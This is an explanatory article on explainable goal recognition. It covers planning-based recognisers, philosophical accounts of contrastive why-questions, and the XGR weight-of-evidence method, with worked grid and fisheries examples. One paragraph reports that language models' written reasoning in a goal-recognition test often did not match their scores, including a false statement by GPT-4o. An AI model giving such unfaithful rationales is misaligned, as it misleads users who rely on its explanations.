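# Why and why-not explanations of the goals an AI system infers

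## What does it mean for an AI system to infer a goal?

Goal recognition is the task of inferring an agent's unstated goal from a sequence of its observed actions. The agent may be a person, a vehicle, a robot or a computer program. The AI system that infers the goal is called the recogniser. Researchers have proposed recognisers for smart homes, workplace safety, driving and the detection of illegal fishing. Software assistants are a newer use. *GUIDE* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI models can work out what people are trying to do in programs such as PowerPoint and Photoshop.

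When a system reports that a vessel is probably fishing illegally, an officer will want to know why it reached that answer, and perhaps why it didn't infer an innocent voyage instead. Explainable goal recognition is the attempt to answer such questions. The explanations it can offer depend heavily on what the recogniser computed.

### The goal recognition problem

Goal recognition takes four inputs, which Alshehri, Abdulrahman and colleagues (2024) write as ⟨Ξ, I, G, O⟩ in *Towards Explainable Goal Recognition Using Weight of Evidence (WoE)*. Ξ is a model of the domain, made up of the facts that can hold in it and the actions that can change them. I is the initial state, G is a finite set of candidate goals, and O is the sequence of observations, each of which pairs an action with a description of the state. The output is a posterior probability P(g | O) for every goal g in G, which is the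 probability of that goal given the observations.

The recogniser assigns probabilities to a fixed list of possible goals. If the list has three destinations, it will divide all the probability among those three, even if the agent is heading to a fourth.

### Recognition by planning

A planner is a program that takes a domain model, a starting state and a goal, and searches for an efficient sequence of actions that leads from that state to the goal. In recognition by planning, the actions are observed and the goal is unknown, so the recogniser checks how well the actions fit a sensible plan for each candidate goal.

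Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (2010), start from the assumption that an agent is more likely to follow a cheap plan than an expensive one. Take a single candidate goal G and call the planner twice. The first call finds the cheapest plan for G that contains the observed actions in their order, at cost c(G, O). The second finds the cheapest plan for G that does not contain them, at cost c(G, not O). If the first plan costs much more than the second, then an agent pursuing G has gone out of its way, and the observations are poor evidence for G. The formula turns the cost difference into odds:

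P(O | G) / P(not O | G) = exp(−β [c(G, O) − c(G, not O)])

The constant β is positive, and a larger β penalises detours more heavily. The two probabilities on the left add up to one, so the odds determine P(O | G). To apply Bayes' rule, the system multiplies each goal's P(O | G) by the probability that goal had before any observations, then rescales the results so that they sum to one.

In one of their examples, an agent crosses an 11-by-11 grid with six possible goals, A to F, where a straight step costs 1 and a diagonal step √2. After six steps, keeping to the observed path costs about 3.17 more than avoiding it if the goal is A, and about 0.83 more if the goal is C. With β set to 1, P(O | A) is about 0.04 and P(O | C) is about 0.30. With equal priors, C is then between seven and eight times as probable as A. The agent eventually reaches E, but not by the shortest path. Their earlier method,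 from 2009, accepted a goal only if some optimal plan for it contained the observed actions, and it would have rejected all six goals on this walk.

The method was accurate in tests but could be slow. Given an optimal planner and half of the hidden plan's actions, it placed the true goal among the top-ranked candidates in every problem across six domains. In the hardest of those domains, a block-stacking puzzle with 20 candidate goals, each problem took more than 20 minutes.

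### The Mirroring algorithm

Planner calls account for much of that computation. Two calls per goal may be acceptable when all the observations are already in, but a recogniser that works while the agent is still moving has to repeat them after every new action. *Heuristic Online Goal Recognition in Continuous Domains* (Vered and Kaminka, 2017) uses a scheme that needs less computation. It is called Mirroring, after the brain's mirror neurons, which respond both to performing an action and to seeing it performed.

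Before the agent moves, the planner finds the best plan from the starting state to each goal. After each observed action, it finds the best way on from the agent's present position to each goal. The algorithm joins the actions so far to that planned remainder, which gives a complete plan for the goal that includes everything the agent has actually done. It then compares this plan with the original best one:

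score(g) = cost of the best plan for g ÷ cost of the observed actions plus the planned remainder to g

A score of 1 means that the agent has wasted no effort if its goal is g. If every goal is assumed to be equally likely at the start, dividing each score by the sum of the scores gives the posterior probabilities. For three goals and eight observed actions, this method requires 27 planner calls, compared with 48 for the 2010 method. Vered and Kaminka add shortcuts that reduce the number further.

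Mirroring loses some information by skipping Ramírez and Geffner's second planner call. Suppose an agent that can only move horizontally or vertically starts by going up, and three goals lie above it: L to the left, M straight ahead, and R to the right. Going up is on a shortest path to each goal, so Mirroring gives all three a score of 1. But the move is better evidence for M, because an agent heading for L or R could have started sideways without a detour, while one heading for M could not. Ramírez and Geffner use almost exactly this case to show the purpose of the second call.

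(Their own formula has a blind spot too. It looks only at the cheapest plan on each side, so if a goal has four equally cheap plans and only one of them contains the observed actions, it treats those actions as an even bet when they should be a one-in-four chance.)

### An agent on a grid

*Explainable Goal Recognition* (Alshehri, Miller and Vered, 2023) aims to explain the output of an algorithm called Mirroring, and illustrates the algorithm with an example small enough to follow by hand. An agent stands on a grid with five rows of nine cells and can move up, down, left or right at a cost of 1 per move. It starts in cell 19, at the left end of the middle row, and could be heading for any of three places, g1, g2 or g3.

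The recogniser observes eight moves. The first four take the agent right, from cell 19 to cell 23. They are part of a best plan for each of the three goals, so each goal has a probability of one third. The fifth move takes the agent right, from 23 to 24. An agent heading for g1 would have gone up at cell 23, so this move counts against g1, while g2 and g3 remain equally likely. The sixth and seventh moves take the agent further right, to cell 26. The eighth takes it up, from 26 to 17, which fits g2 and counts against g3.

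| After move | Cost of reaching g1 by way of the observed moves | Score of g1 | Probability of g2 (and of g3) | Probability of g1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (right, 23 to 24) | 8 | 6/8 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| 6 (right, 24 to 25) | 10 | 6/10 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| 7 (right, 25 to 26) | 12 | 6/12 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The probabilities are the published ones. The costs are a reconstruction that assumes the shortest route to g1 is six moves long, which reproduces the published figures. After the fifth move, for example, the agent would need three more moves to reach g1 (one back to cell 23 and two onward), for a total of eight. The score of g1 is then 6/8, or 0.75, and the other two goals each score 1. Dividing each score by the total of 2.75 gives probabilities of 0.27 for g1 and 0.36 for each of the others. After the eighth move, g2 is the most probable goal, g3 is some way behind it, and g1 is last.

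The probability of g1 falls slowly because of the scoring rule. By the seventh move, an agent heading for g1 would have to walk twice as far in total as it needed to, yet g1 still has a fifth of the probability. Under Ramírez and Geffner's exponential rule, with β at 1, the same six wasted moves would reduce P(O | g1) to about 0.002. Two recognisers can therefore rank the goals identically after the same walk but assign very different probabilities to the lower-ranked goal, and any explanation based on those probabilities will reflect the difference.

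### How recognisers are built now

Goal recognition by planning requires someone to write a domain model, which takes a lot of work and is infeasible in many real settings. The older approach requires someone to write a library of known plans for known goals. In *Goal Recognition via Variational Causality*, Wen and Amado (2025) distinguish these model-based recognisers from model-free ones, which don't need a hand-written model. In their model-free method, a reinforcement-learning agent repeatedly tries to reach each candidate goal, and the recogniser builds a causal model from the attempts. They also criticise many model-free recognisers as black boxes that give users little way to tell what an answer was based on.

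Learned recognisers have become more flexible about which goals they can recognise. *GRAML* (Shamir and Mirsky, 2025) trains a network to place action sequences that lead to the same goal close together and the rest far apart. A single example can then be enough to add a new goal, though somebody still has to supply it.

Overconfidence is a more awkward problem, and it bears directly on explanation. Vehicles on a roundabout follow the same arc until they exit, much as the agent on the grid follows the same row whichever goal it has, so until then a good recogniser should not give any exit a high probability. In *WoRD*, Anschel and Keren (2026) compared recognisers on recorded roundabout traffic. A standard neural classifier gave a wrong exit a probability of at least 0.92 at 48% of the moments tested, compared with 14% for their own recogniser. Their recogniser generates plausible trajectories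 to each candidate exit that fit the path so far, then weighs the exits by Bayes' rule. It, too, must be given the candidate goals in advance.

Language models can also recognise goals without being trained for the task. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026) replaces the planner with a language model, which predicts what a human partner would do under each candidate goal and compares the predictions with what the partner did. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) gives models the four inputs, asks for a score per goal, and compares the results with a method that counts landmarks, the actions that any plan for a given goal must include. As the visible share of the actions rose from 10% to 100%, the landmark method's accuracy rose from 44.8% to 98.8%.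 The accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI's small open-weight model, rose from 67.3% to 96.9%, and that of GPT-5.4, OpenAI's frontier model at the time of the tests, rose from 47.3% to 78.5%. The older GPT-4o started at 44.3%, dropped to between 32% and 38% when part of the actions was visible, and ended at 44.8%.

GPT-OSS's early lead is less meaningful than it looks, because an answer counted as correct if the true goal was among the top-scored candidates, and GPT-OSS returned more of them. With 10% of the actions visible, it returned almost five candidates on average, compared with 1.3 for the landmark method.

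In the same experiment, each model had to give its scores before writing out its reasoning, and the two often did not match. GPT-4o once wrote that none of the candidate goals mentioned a certain block, when several did. Evidently, a recogniser can give a fluent reason for a goal even when that reason played no part in the inference.

### Inferring a goal, explaining the inference, and making a goal obvious

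Part of the confusion here is verbal, because inferring a goal is already a kind of explaining. Philosophers call it abduction, or inference to the best explanation. For example, if an agent walks right seven times and then turns upward, the goal of reaching g2 explains its actions.

Explaining the inference works in the opposite direction, using the observed actions to explain the recogniser's conclusion. If somebody asks why the recogniser inferred g2, the answer cites an action, such as the move up from cell 26. A recogniser may be excellent at inferring goals and still offer no explanation of its inferences. Alshehri and colleagues therefore built a separate model, XGR (eXplainable Goal Recognition), which takes the recogniser's probabilities and ranks the observed actions by weight of evidence, a measure of how strongly an observation favours one hypothesis over another.

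Other work changes the agent's behaviour to make its goal easier to infer. Persiani and Hellström, in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, define legible planning as making plans that best distinguish their goal from the other candidates for an observer. The first four moves on the grid don't help by that standard, because they fit every candidate goal. A related approach, goal recognition design, changes the environment so that agents have to reveal their goals sooner. Both approaches require control over the agent or its surroundings, which nobody has in the case of a fishing vessel that is trying to hide its goal.

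In all of these cases, the goals are those that the recogniser attributes to the observed agent. Whether the recogniser has goals of its own is a separate question. An inferred goal remains a hypothesis about the agent, even when it comes with a good explanation. Sometimes the observed agent is itself an AI system. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) observed a language model navigating small grid mazes towards a goal square. When they left a useless key in the maze, the model picked it up in 17% of its runs, and 75% of its wasted moves went towards the key. An observer who saw only the moves might well have listed the key as a candidate goal. Arghal and colleagues hold that there is no established method for reliably attributing goals to such systems and that behaviour alone is not enough, so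 they also examined the model's internal activations.

People who question such a hypothesis usually have an alternative in mind, and ask why the system inferred g2 and not g1. The fact in such a question is what happened or what the system concluded, here that the agent is heading for g2. The foil is the alternative they contrast it with, here g1. If the foil were g3, the answer would change, because a different move counts against g3.

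## How does a contrastive question differ from a plain one?

The same why-question can need different explanations, depending on the foil. The philosopher Alan Garfinkel illustrated this in 1981 with a story about the American bank robber Willie Sutton, retold in *Contrastive explanation* (Miller, 2021). A journalist asked Sutton why he robbed banks, and Sutton replied that banks were where the money was. His reply explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the journalist presumably wanted to know why he robbed anything rather than earning an honest living. Garfinkel concluded that people always explain a state of affairs against a definite range of alternatives.

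A plain question ("why P?") leaves the alternatives unstated, while a contrastive question ("why P rather than Q?") states one. Philosophers disagree about how much difference this makes, and in goal recognition their disagreement affects which observed actions can count as an answer.

### The contrast class

Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, gave the idea a formal shape. The text comes from his book *The Scientific Image*. An explanation, on his view, is an answer to a why-question, and a why-question has three parts:

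Q = ⟨P_k, X, R⟩

P_k is the topic, the thing to explain. X is the contrast class, a set of alternatives that includes the topic. R is the relevance relation, which specifies what sort of reason the questioner wants. Someone who asks why blood circulates may want a mechanism (the heart pumps it) or a function (it carries oxygen around the body). Similarly, someone who asks why a recogniser inferred g2 may want to know which moves pointed to g2 or how the scoring rule works.

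A direct answer has the form "P_k in contrast to the rest of X because A". Anyone who gives it claims that the topic P_k is true, the other members of X are false, A is true, and A is relevant. The question already presupposes the first two claims, so it has no direct answer if either is false. After the agent's fourth move on the grid, for example, "why g2 rather than g1?" has no answer because the two goals are still tied. The right response is what van Fraassen calls a correction, which denies something the question presupposes.

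He also asks what makes one answer better than another. A good answer favours the topic over its alternatives, which is different from making the topic probable. His example has a thousand possible outcomes. Ten of them, including E1, start at 0.099 each, and the other 990 share the remaining hundredth. Then comes an answer A, which lowers E1 to 0.090 but lowers its nine close rivals to almost nothing. E1 is now less probable than before, yet A is a good answer to "why E1 rather than the others?", because E1 stands far above all of them. (The printed probabilities add up to only a tenth once A is in. Spreading the missing nine tenths over the other 999 outcomes gives each less than 0.001, so the point survives.)

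Measuring favouring requires setting aside the knowledge that the topic is true, since otherwise its probability is 1 from the start. Van Fraassen admits that he can't say much about which background knowledge to keep. This is easier for a recogniser, which can compare its probabilities before and after an observation.

The relevance relation is the weakest part of van Fraassen's account. Kitcher and Wesley Salmon argue that context alone cannot solve the traditional problems of explanation. If nothing limits what may count as relevant, then anything can explain anything. If something does limit it, then theories must have an objective virtue beyond fitting the observations, which van Fraassen would not accept. The lack of a limit is a practical worry for AI systems. An officer might be satisfied with a vessel's suspicious name as an explanation, even if the name played no part in the calculation.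 Whatever the officer's interests, an explanation of an inference should cite only things that affected it.

### Making the difference

Lipton's *Making a Difference* offers a causal account of contrastive explanation. To explain why P happened rather than Q, we cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the case of Q. Lipton had already named this the Difference Condition in 1990.

His main example concerns two men, Smith and Jones, and paresis, a disease that untreated syphilis can cause. Smith rather than Jones contracted paresis because only Smith had syphilis. If Jones had syphilis too, Smith's syphilis would still be a cause of his paresis, but it would no longer explain why he contracted it and Jones didn't. Similarly, a drought may explain why a famine struck India this year rather than in other years, but not why it struck India rather than other countries that had the same drought.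 The government's failure to store food might explain that.

The philosopher David Lewis had proposed something similar, that we explain why P happened rather than Q by citing a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q, if Q had happened. His example was his own trip to Monash University in Australia in 1979. Monash had invited him, and this explains why he went there rather than to Oxford. He also went because he wanted to be among good friends, but he had good friends in Oxford too, so this doesn't explain the contrast. Lipton agrees about both causes, but considers what would follow if Oxford had also invited Lewis. The Monash invitation would still pass Lewis's test, since it would never have caused a trip to Oxford, but it would no longer explain why he chose Monash, because both universities had invited him.

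On the grid, the first four moves are like the friends in Lewis's example. They belong in any full account of why g2 fits the walk, but they fit g1 equally well, so they cannot explain why the system inferred g2 rather than g1. The fifth move can, because an agent heading for g1 would have gone up at cell 23 instead of right. If the foil is g3, the fifth move no longer explains the inference, but the eighth does.

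Lipton says that his account is too simple as it stands. It works well when there are two actual cases to compare, such as Smith and Jones, but less well for the question of why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell, where there is only one thermometer and its mercury only rose. A recogniser usually has the same problem, since it has seen one agent take one walk. If it has a planner, it can supply the missing case by working out what an agent heading for g1 would have done at cell 23. Lipton also leaves open what to say when there are several differences. The sixth and seventh moves also count against g1, and the Difference Condition gives no way to choose among the three moves.

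### Contrast in a causal model

Miller, who later worked on XGR, put the Difference Condition into a form that a program could use. He built on structural causal models, which are sets of variables with equations that give the values of some variables in terms of others. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl had used these models to define an explanation as a fact that, if true, would be an actual cause of the event. Roughly, a variable's value is an actual cause of an outcome if a different value would have changed the outcome, sometimes only with certain other variables held fixed.

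Miller requires the answer to a contrastive question to refer both to a cause of the fact and to a cause of the foil that did not hold. The answer therefore pairs the value that a variable actually had with a different value of the same variable that would have helped cause the foil.

An invented recogniser for a fisheries patrol shows how this works. It has two inputs, a vessel's speed (slow or steady) and its position (inside or outside an area closed to fishing), and one equation for its conclusion:

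- slow and inside: illegal fishing
- slow and outside: lawful fishing
- steady, wherever it is: passing through

The patrol observes a slow vessel inside the area, and the system concludes that it is fishing illegally. The vessel's speed and location both caused this conclusion, since changing either one would change it. An answer to "why illegal fishing?" could therefore cite both.

A contrastive question adds a foil, and its answer gives the causes that differ between the conclusion and the foil. If the question is why illegal fishing rather than lawful fishing, the answer is the pair ⟨inside, outside⟩, because lawful fishing would have needed a slow vessel outside the area. Low speed is left out because it is common to both. If the foil is passing through, the answer is ⟨slow, steady⟩. Position is left out because a steady vessel counts as passing through whether it is inside or outside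 the area. The two answers have nothing in common, although they explain the same conclusion.

In both questions the foil is hypothetical. Miller calls such questions counterfactual and distinguishes them from bi-factual questions, which are about why P happened one time but Q happened another. The patrol might ask why the system concluded that this vessel was fishing illegally but the previous one was passing through. If the previous vessel held a steady speed outside the area, the two differ in both speed and position. Only speed belongs in the answer, because position did not help cause the earlier conclusion.

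Bi-factual questions are easy to overlook. Miller knew of no work in AI that addressed them, although he cites a study of intensive-care clinicians using an AI diagnostic tool, some of whom wanted to see past patients with similar symptoms but not necessarily the same diagnosis. His other label, "counterfactual", is a little unfortunate because a counterfactual explanation normally states what would have had to be different for another outcome to occur, which is not what a question with a hypothetical foil asks for.

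### Four questions about one inference

The patrol example doesn't clearly show why the distinction matters. The contrastive answer is that the vessel was slow and not steady, and a steady speed would also have changed the conclusion to "passing through". The answers differ in the grid example, where the system has inferred g2 after all eight moves and somebody asks about g1.

| Question | What the answer must supply | An answer on the grid |
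|---|---|---|
| Why g2? | Reasons for g2 | All eight moves fit a shortest route to g2. |
| Why not g1? | Reasons against g1 | The agent walked on past cell 23, which an agent heading for g1 had no reason to do. |
| Why g2 rather than g1? | A difference between the two | At cell 23 the agent went right, towards g2. For g1 it would have gone up. |
| What would have made it g1? | A change that would have put g1 first | The system could have started with g1 more than twice as probable as either other goal. |

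With only two candidate goals, the first three questions would have much the same answer, because any evidence against one goal is evidence for the other. With a third goal, the answers can differ. For instance, the eighth move is a good answer to "why g2?" because it is a good reason to prefer g2 to g3. But on an open grid it is no reason to prefer g2 to g1, since going up from cell 26 brings the agent one step closer to both.

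"Why not g1?" and "why g2 rather than g1?" usually have the same answer, but not always. Suppose the agent had taken a step down. That step would have been a detour on the way to g1, and so a reason against g1. But it would have been just as much of a detour on the way to g2, so it would do little to explain why the system inferred g2 rather than g1.

The fourth question is the one that people most often confuse with the third. The contrastive answer is that an agent heading for g1 would have gone up at cell 23. The reverse does not hold, at least on a grid without walls. If the agent had gone up there, the system would not have inferred g1, because an agent heading for g2 also has to go up at some point and can do so at cell 23 before going right. A move up would therefore have left g1 and g2 tied under Mirroring.

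The starting probabilities don't explain why g2 beat g1, because they were one third for every goal. But different starting probabilities could have changed the result. After eight moves g1 has a score of 6/12 and g2 has a score of 1. If the system had weighted those scores by a starting probability for g1 more than twice that of either rival, g1 would have finished first even with the same moves. The fifth move does answer the contrastive question, although changing it would not have produced the foil.

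Lipton does see a link between contrast and counterfactuals. He thinks people who ask why something happened often want to know how things would have been different earlier if it had not happened. That question is usually impossible to answer as it stands. If there had been no famine in India, we can't tell whether there would have been no drought or the government would have stored more food. A foil can specify which alternative is in question, and it holds fixed whatever the fact and the foil have in common. Comparing India with other countries that had the drought holds the drought fixed, so the question is only about the other differences. Similarly, the foil g1 holds fixed the equal starting probabilities and the first four moves. Somebody who asks what would have made the system infer g1 has set no such limit, so any change that would have led to g1 counts as an answer.

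Miller complains that explainable AI mostly blurs this distinction. He found that many systems answer why-not questions, but most give counterfactual answers and make no explicit use of the difference between the fact and the foil. He concedes that using that difference may be trivial for an algorithm, but he worries about the people who have to understand the answer.

### Can one do without the contrast?

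Some philosophers think that contrastive questions are a kind of plain question. Dennis Temple argued in 1988 that "why P rather than Q?" just means "why P and not Q?", which is an ordinary why-question about a longer statement. When P and Q cannot both be true, it seems enough to explain P and point out that P rules out Q. A recogniser could already do this by saying that the walk fits g2 best and that only one goal can come first, so g1 did not. David-Hillel Ruben defended a related reduction that also requires showing a connection between the two, such as P having prevented Q.

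The first of Lipton's two replies to the simple version is that P often doesn't rule out Q. Smith's illness didn't prevent Jones's, yet it makes sense to ask why Smith rather than Jones fell ill. Ruben can partly answer this objection by allowing connections other than prevention. The objection also matters less for a recogniser whose candidate goals exclude one another.

The stronger reply is that explaining P and noting that it excludes Q is not enough to explain why P happened rather than Q. If Johnson wins a race at high altitude, where he does particularly well, the altitude may explain why he beat Christie, who has no such talent. It does not explain why he beat Williams, who is also a high-altitude specialist. If explaining P and noting that it excludes Q were enough, whatever explained Johnson's victory over one rival would explain his victory over every other. The recogniser's easy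 answer, "The walk fits g2 best", has the same defect. It is the same whether the user asks about g1 or g3, so it doesn't show either user which move mattered.

Miller also reports Lipton's argument that it takes less effort to answer a contrastive question than to explain "P and not Q", which requires explaining each half in full. If the question of why a barn burned down rather than staying up were treated as "P and not Q", the answer would have to cover both the oxygen in the air and why barns don't usually burn, which is more than the asker wants. A contrastive answer can be shorter because it leaves out whatever the two sides share.

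Most of the reduction can be saved using a proposal by Christopher Hitchcock, a philosopher who analyses explanation in terms of probability. He proposed that to explain why P rather than Q is to explain P while taking for granted that one of the two is true. A recogniser can do this by dropping g3 and rescaling the probabilities of g1 and g2. After four moves, each then has a probability of 50%. The probability of g2 rises to 57% after the fifth move and 67% after the seventh, and the eighth does not change it. The first four moves therefore favour neither goal, as Lipton's account implies. For a recogniser, the philosophical dispute matters little, provided that it uses the foil to narrow down the possibilities. It should not explain g2 in general and treat the rejection of g1 as a by-product.

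### Does every why-question have a hidden foil?

Work on explainable AI often treats all why-questions as contrastive. Miller writes that people ask "why P rather than Q?" instead of "why P?", and often leave Q for the listener to work out. In *Contrastive Explanations of BDI Agents*, Winikoff also takes it as known that people ask contrastive questions, and therefore extends a method for explaining the choices of BDI agents, which are programs built around beliefs, desires and intentions.

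There is decent evidence that people often have a foil in mind when they ask why, though it doesn't show that they always do. Miller cites user studies in which "why not?" questions proved important to users of context-aware software, and in which users of a virtual pilot particularly wanted information about contrast cases. The early medical expert system MYCIN already let users ask why it hadn't done something. A system should therefore be able to deal with a foil when a user has one in mind.

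The philosophical case that why-questions are always contrastive rests mostly on their ambiguity. The answer to "Why did Adam eat the apple?" depends on the alternative. If the alternative was a pear, the answer is that Eve offered him an apple. If the alternative was to refuse, the answer has to give his motive. Van Fraassen takes such cases to show that a why-question is incomplete until the context supplies a contrast class. Someone might object that they have no particular alternative in mind. The undated notes *Some Reduction Theorems on "Why?" Questions* answer that when nobody states a second option, the default is the negation of the first. "Why P?" then means "why P rather than not P?", so on this view every why-question is contrastive.

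A plain question "why P?" can be read as "why P rather than not-P?", but this adds very little. Ruben called "why did it happen rather than not?" a tedious way of asking why it happened. According to the notes, van Fraassen's favouring reduces to positive relevance when not-P is the only foil. A good answer is then one that raises the probability of P, which a plain explanation was already supposed to do. Lipton is more careful and says only that many why-questions are contrastive. He also gives a reason to name a specific foil where possible: "not P" covers far too many possibilities.

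In goal recognition, "not P" covers far fewer alternatives. On the grid, "not g2" can only mean g1 or g3, so a plain "why g2?" has a contrast class even if the user didn't think of one. A full answer would have to cite both the fifth move and the eighth. If the user names a foil, the answer only needs to cover the part they are missing. That removes just one move on a grid with three goals, but it could shorten the answer a great deal in a domain with 20 candidate goals and a long series of actions.

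The hidden foil may also be missing from the list of candidates. An officer who asks "why illegal fishing?" may suspect that the vessel has broken down. If the list doesn't include that possibility, the recogniser has no probability for it and can't contrast it with illegal fishing.

Alshehri and colleagues' XGR takes two groups of goals from the recogniser, those the recogniser predicted and those it did not. A user can ask "why goal g?" about a goal in the first group and "why not goal g′?" about one in the second. XGR answers the first question even if the user never mentions an alternative, and it doesn't try to guess one.

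## How does a system explain why it inferred this goal?

A user who asks "why g2?" wants to know which observed actions supported g2. XGR ranks the actions by weight of evidence, a measure that Alan Turing and other British codebreakers used during the Second World War. XGR's formula leaves out one term, and this affects which action XGR cites.

### Weight of evidence

Let h and h′ be two competing hypotheses and e a piece of evidence. Bayes' rule gives the probability of h after the evidence:

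P(h | e) = P(h) × P(e | h) / P(e)

The same rule holds for h′. Dividing one equation by the other cancels P(e) and leaves a relation between odds:

P(h | e) / P(h′ | e) = [P(h) / P(h′)] × [P(e | h) / P(e | h′)]

In words, the odds after the evidence are the odds before it multiplied by a factor. The factor is how many times more probable the evidence is under h than under h′, and the weight of evidence is its logarithm:

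woe(h/h′ : e) = log [P(e | h) / P(e | h′)]

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into an addition. In *Weight of Evidence* (1985), the statistician I. J. Good writes that the initial log odds plus the weight of evidence equal the final log odds. The weight of evidence is therefore the change in log odds that the evidence causes. A positive weight favours h, a negative weight favours h′, and a weight of zero leaves the odds unchanged.

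One of Good's examples is a die that may be loaded to show a six a third of the time instead of a sixth. A six is twice as probable with the loaded die as with a fair one, so each six doubles the odds that the die is loaded. The weight of a six is log 2, or 0.69 in natural logarithms. A throw other than a six has a probability of 2/3 with the loaded die and 5/6 with the fair one, so it multiplies the odds by 4/5 and has a weight of −0.22. About three such throws cancel out one six.

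Good, who had worked with Turing on the codebreaking, also explains why the measure has to be a logarithm. He thinks the weight of a piece of evidence should depend only on how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true and how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. The hypothesis's final probability should then depend only on this weight and its initial probability. The weight must therefore be a function of the ratio between the two probabilities of the evidence. If weights should also add up, that function has to be the logarithm, apart from the choice of unit.

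Good objects to the more obvious measure, the change in the hypothesis's probability, because equal changes can require evidence of very different strength. Rises from 50% to 75% and from 75% to 100% are both 25 points, but the first only triples the odds, while the second would take infinitely strong evidence.

Turing measured weight of evidence in decibans, taking ten times the base-10 logarithm of the Bayes factor. One deciban multiplies the odds by about 5/4, and Good considered it roughly the smallest weight of evidence that a person can perceive. XGR uses natural logarithms, so one deciban equals 0.23 on its scale.

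When there are several pieces of evidence, their weights add up in a particular way. Good (2003), in *The accumulation of imprecise weights of evidence*, gives the rule for two pieces:

W(h : e₁ and e₂) = W(h : e₁) + W(h : e₂ | e₁)

The last term is the weight of e₂ for someone who already knows e₁. If a second witness only repeats what the first one told him, his testimony may sound impressive on its own but adds nothing to the case. Good likewise gives zero weight to the second use of the same piece of evidence.

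### From classifiers to goals

Statisticians used weight of evidence long before anyone used it to explain AI systems. Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, applied it to classifiers, programs that assign an input to one of several classes. Suppose a classifier diagnoses flu. Widely used explanation methods such as LIME and SHAP score each symptom by its contribution to the probability of flu. Their method instead compares how probable the symptom is if the patient has flu with how probable it is under an alternative diagnosis. If fever is twice as probable with flu as without it, its weight is log 2, regardless of how common flu is.

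They chose weight of evidence because it met most of their requirements for a good explanation. They wanted explanations to contrast the prediction with an alternative, account for every rejected alternative, break down into simple parts, use quantities people can understand, and leave out minor facts. Weight of evidence is contrastive by definition because it always compares two hypotheses, and it breaks down into parts because weights can be added together.

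With many classes, a single contrast is not very informative, because an explanation of why the classifier chose flu over a thousand other diseases would have to cover all thousand. The method therefore rules out the alternatives in stages. In the flu example, it first explains why the classifier favoured viral diseases over bacterial ones, then why it favoured flu over other viral diseases. At each stage, it shows the odds before the evidence and the weight each symptom adds. If the classes have no natural grouping, each stage is meant to rule out about half of the remaining ones, so 64 classes would take around six stages.

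Under Good's rule, each symptom's weight is conditional on the symptoms already counted, so the order of counting can change the individual weights but not their total. Symptoms have no natural order, so Alvarez-Melis and colleagues suggest choosing an order at random or sorting the symptoms by weight. Goal recognition is easier because an agent's actions already come in a natural order.

Weight of evidence is also easier to calculate for a goal recogniser than for many classifiers. Many classifiers never compute how probable a symptom is given a disease, so someone has to estimate this with a separate model. If a recogniser reports the probability of every goal after each action, the weight of an action for a goal is just the goal's log odds after the action minus its log odds before.

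Alvarez-Melis and colleagues tested their tool on ten machine-learning practitioners, who used it to answer questions about a program that sorted news articles into six categories. During the tutorial, which took about 40 minutes, seven of them struggled with prior probabilities. Still, seven of the ten accurately answered questions about why the program had rejected certain categories. Two gave wrong answers because they confused a negative weight with a negative value of the feature. The test suggests that people can use these explanations after some training, but it had no comparison group, and its participants were much more technical than the average user of a recogniser.

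### How XGR answers "why?"

Alshehri and colleagues adapted this method to goal recognition. Their version, XGR, takes as input the predicted and rejected goals, the observed actions in order, and the recogniser's probability for each goal after each action.

XGR goes through the actions one at a time. For each action, it pairs every predicted goal g with every rejected goal g′ and computes a score:

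score of action i = log [P(g | Oᵢ) / P(g′ | Oᵢ)]

Oᵢ stands for the actions up to and including i. Each pair of goals gets a list of scores. To answer "why g?", XGR finds the highest score in the lists for g. The action with that score is the observational marker, and XGR cites it as the reason for the inference. If several actions tie, it cites them all.

On the grid, the first four moves favour no goal over another. After the fifth, sixth and seventh moves, the recogniser predicts both g2 and g3 and rejects only g1. After the eighth, it predicts g2 alone, so g3 joins the rejected goals. The lists for g2 are then:

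- g2 against g1: 0.28 (fifth move), 0.51 (sixth), 0.69 (seventh), 0.85 (eighth)
- g2 against g3: 0.18 (eighth)

(The 2024 paper numbers the moves inconsistently. One of its tables and part of its text label the fifth to seventh moves as 4 to 6, while its worked answers use the numbers above, as the 2023 paper does.)

The highest score is 0.85, so the eighth move is the observational marker. XGR's answer to "why g2?" is ["Because the agent has moved up from cell 26 to cell 17"](#).

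 The sentence mentions neither g1 nor g3. XGR uses contrasts to choose the action but gives a plain explanation.

This takes very little computation, because the recogniser has already produced the probabilities. In tests on eight benchmark domains, XGR spent almost all of its running time on the planning it does for why-not answers. Going by the published averages, the rest of XGR's work took less than a tenth of a second per problem, even in domains where the recogniser needed minutes.

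### Total evidence and added evidence

Alshehri and colleagues describe the scores as measuring the relative importance of each observation. But the formula gives the log odds after an action, not the change in log odds that the action caused. With equal starting probabilities, this is the total weight of all the evidence so far. What a single action added is the difference between its score and the one before:

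| Move | Odds of g2 against g1 after the move | Total evidence (XGR's score) | Added evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (right, 23 to 24) | 4 to 3 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 6 (right, 24 to 25) | 5 to 3 | 0.51 | 0.23 |
| 7 (right, 25 to 26) | 2 to 1 | 0.69 | 0.18 |
| 8 (up, 26 to 17) | 7 to 3 | 0.85 | 0.16 |

The fifth move added the most to the total and was the first to distinguish g2 from g1. XGR instead cites the eighth move, which added the least of the four, because the total kept growing and was highest at the last move.

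The published score of 0.85 for the eighth move is slightly odd. On an open grid, that move favours neither g1 nor g2, so the odds should stay at 2 to 1 and the score at 0.69. The published score fits a 14-move route to g1, which the agent would face if walls forced it back down to the middle row. Without such walls, the problem with the formula would be even clearer, because the eighth move would tie with the seventh for the highest score on that list despite adding nothing to the case against g1.

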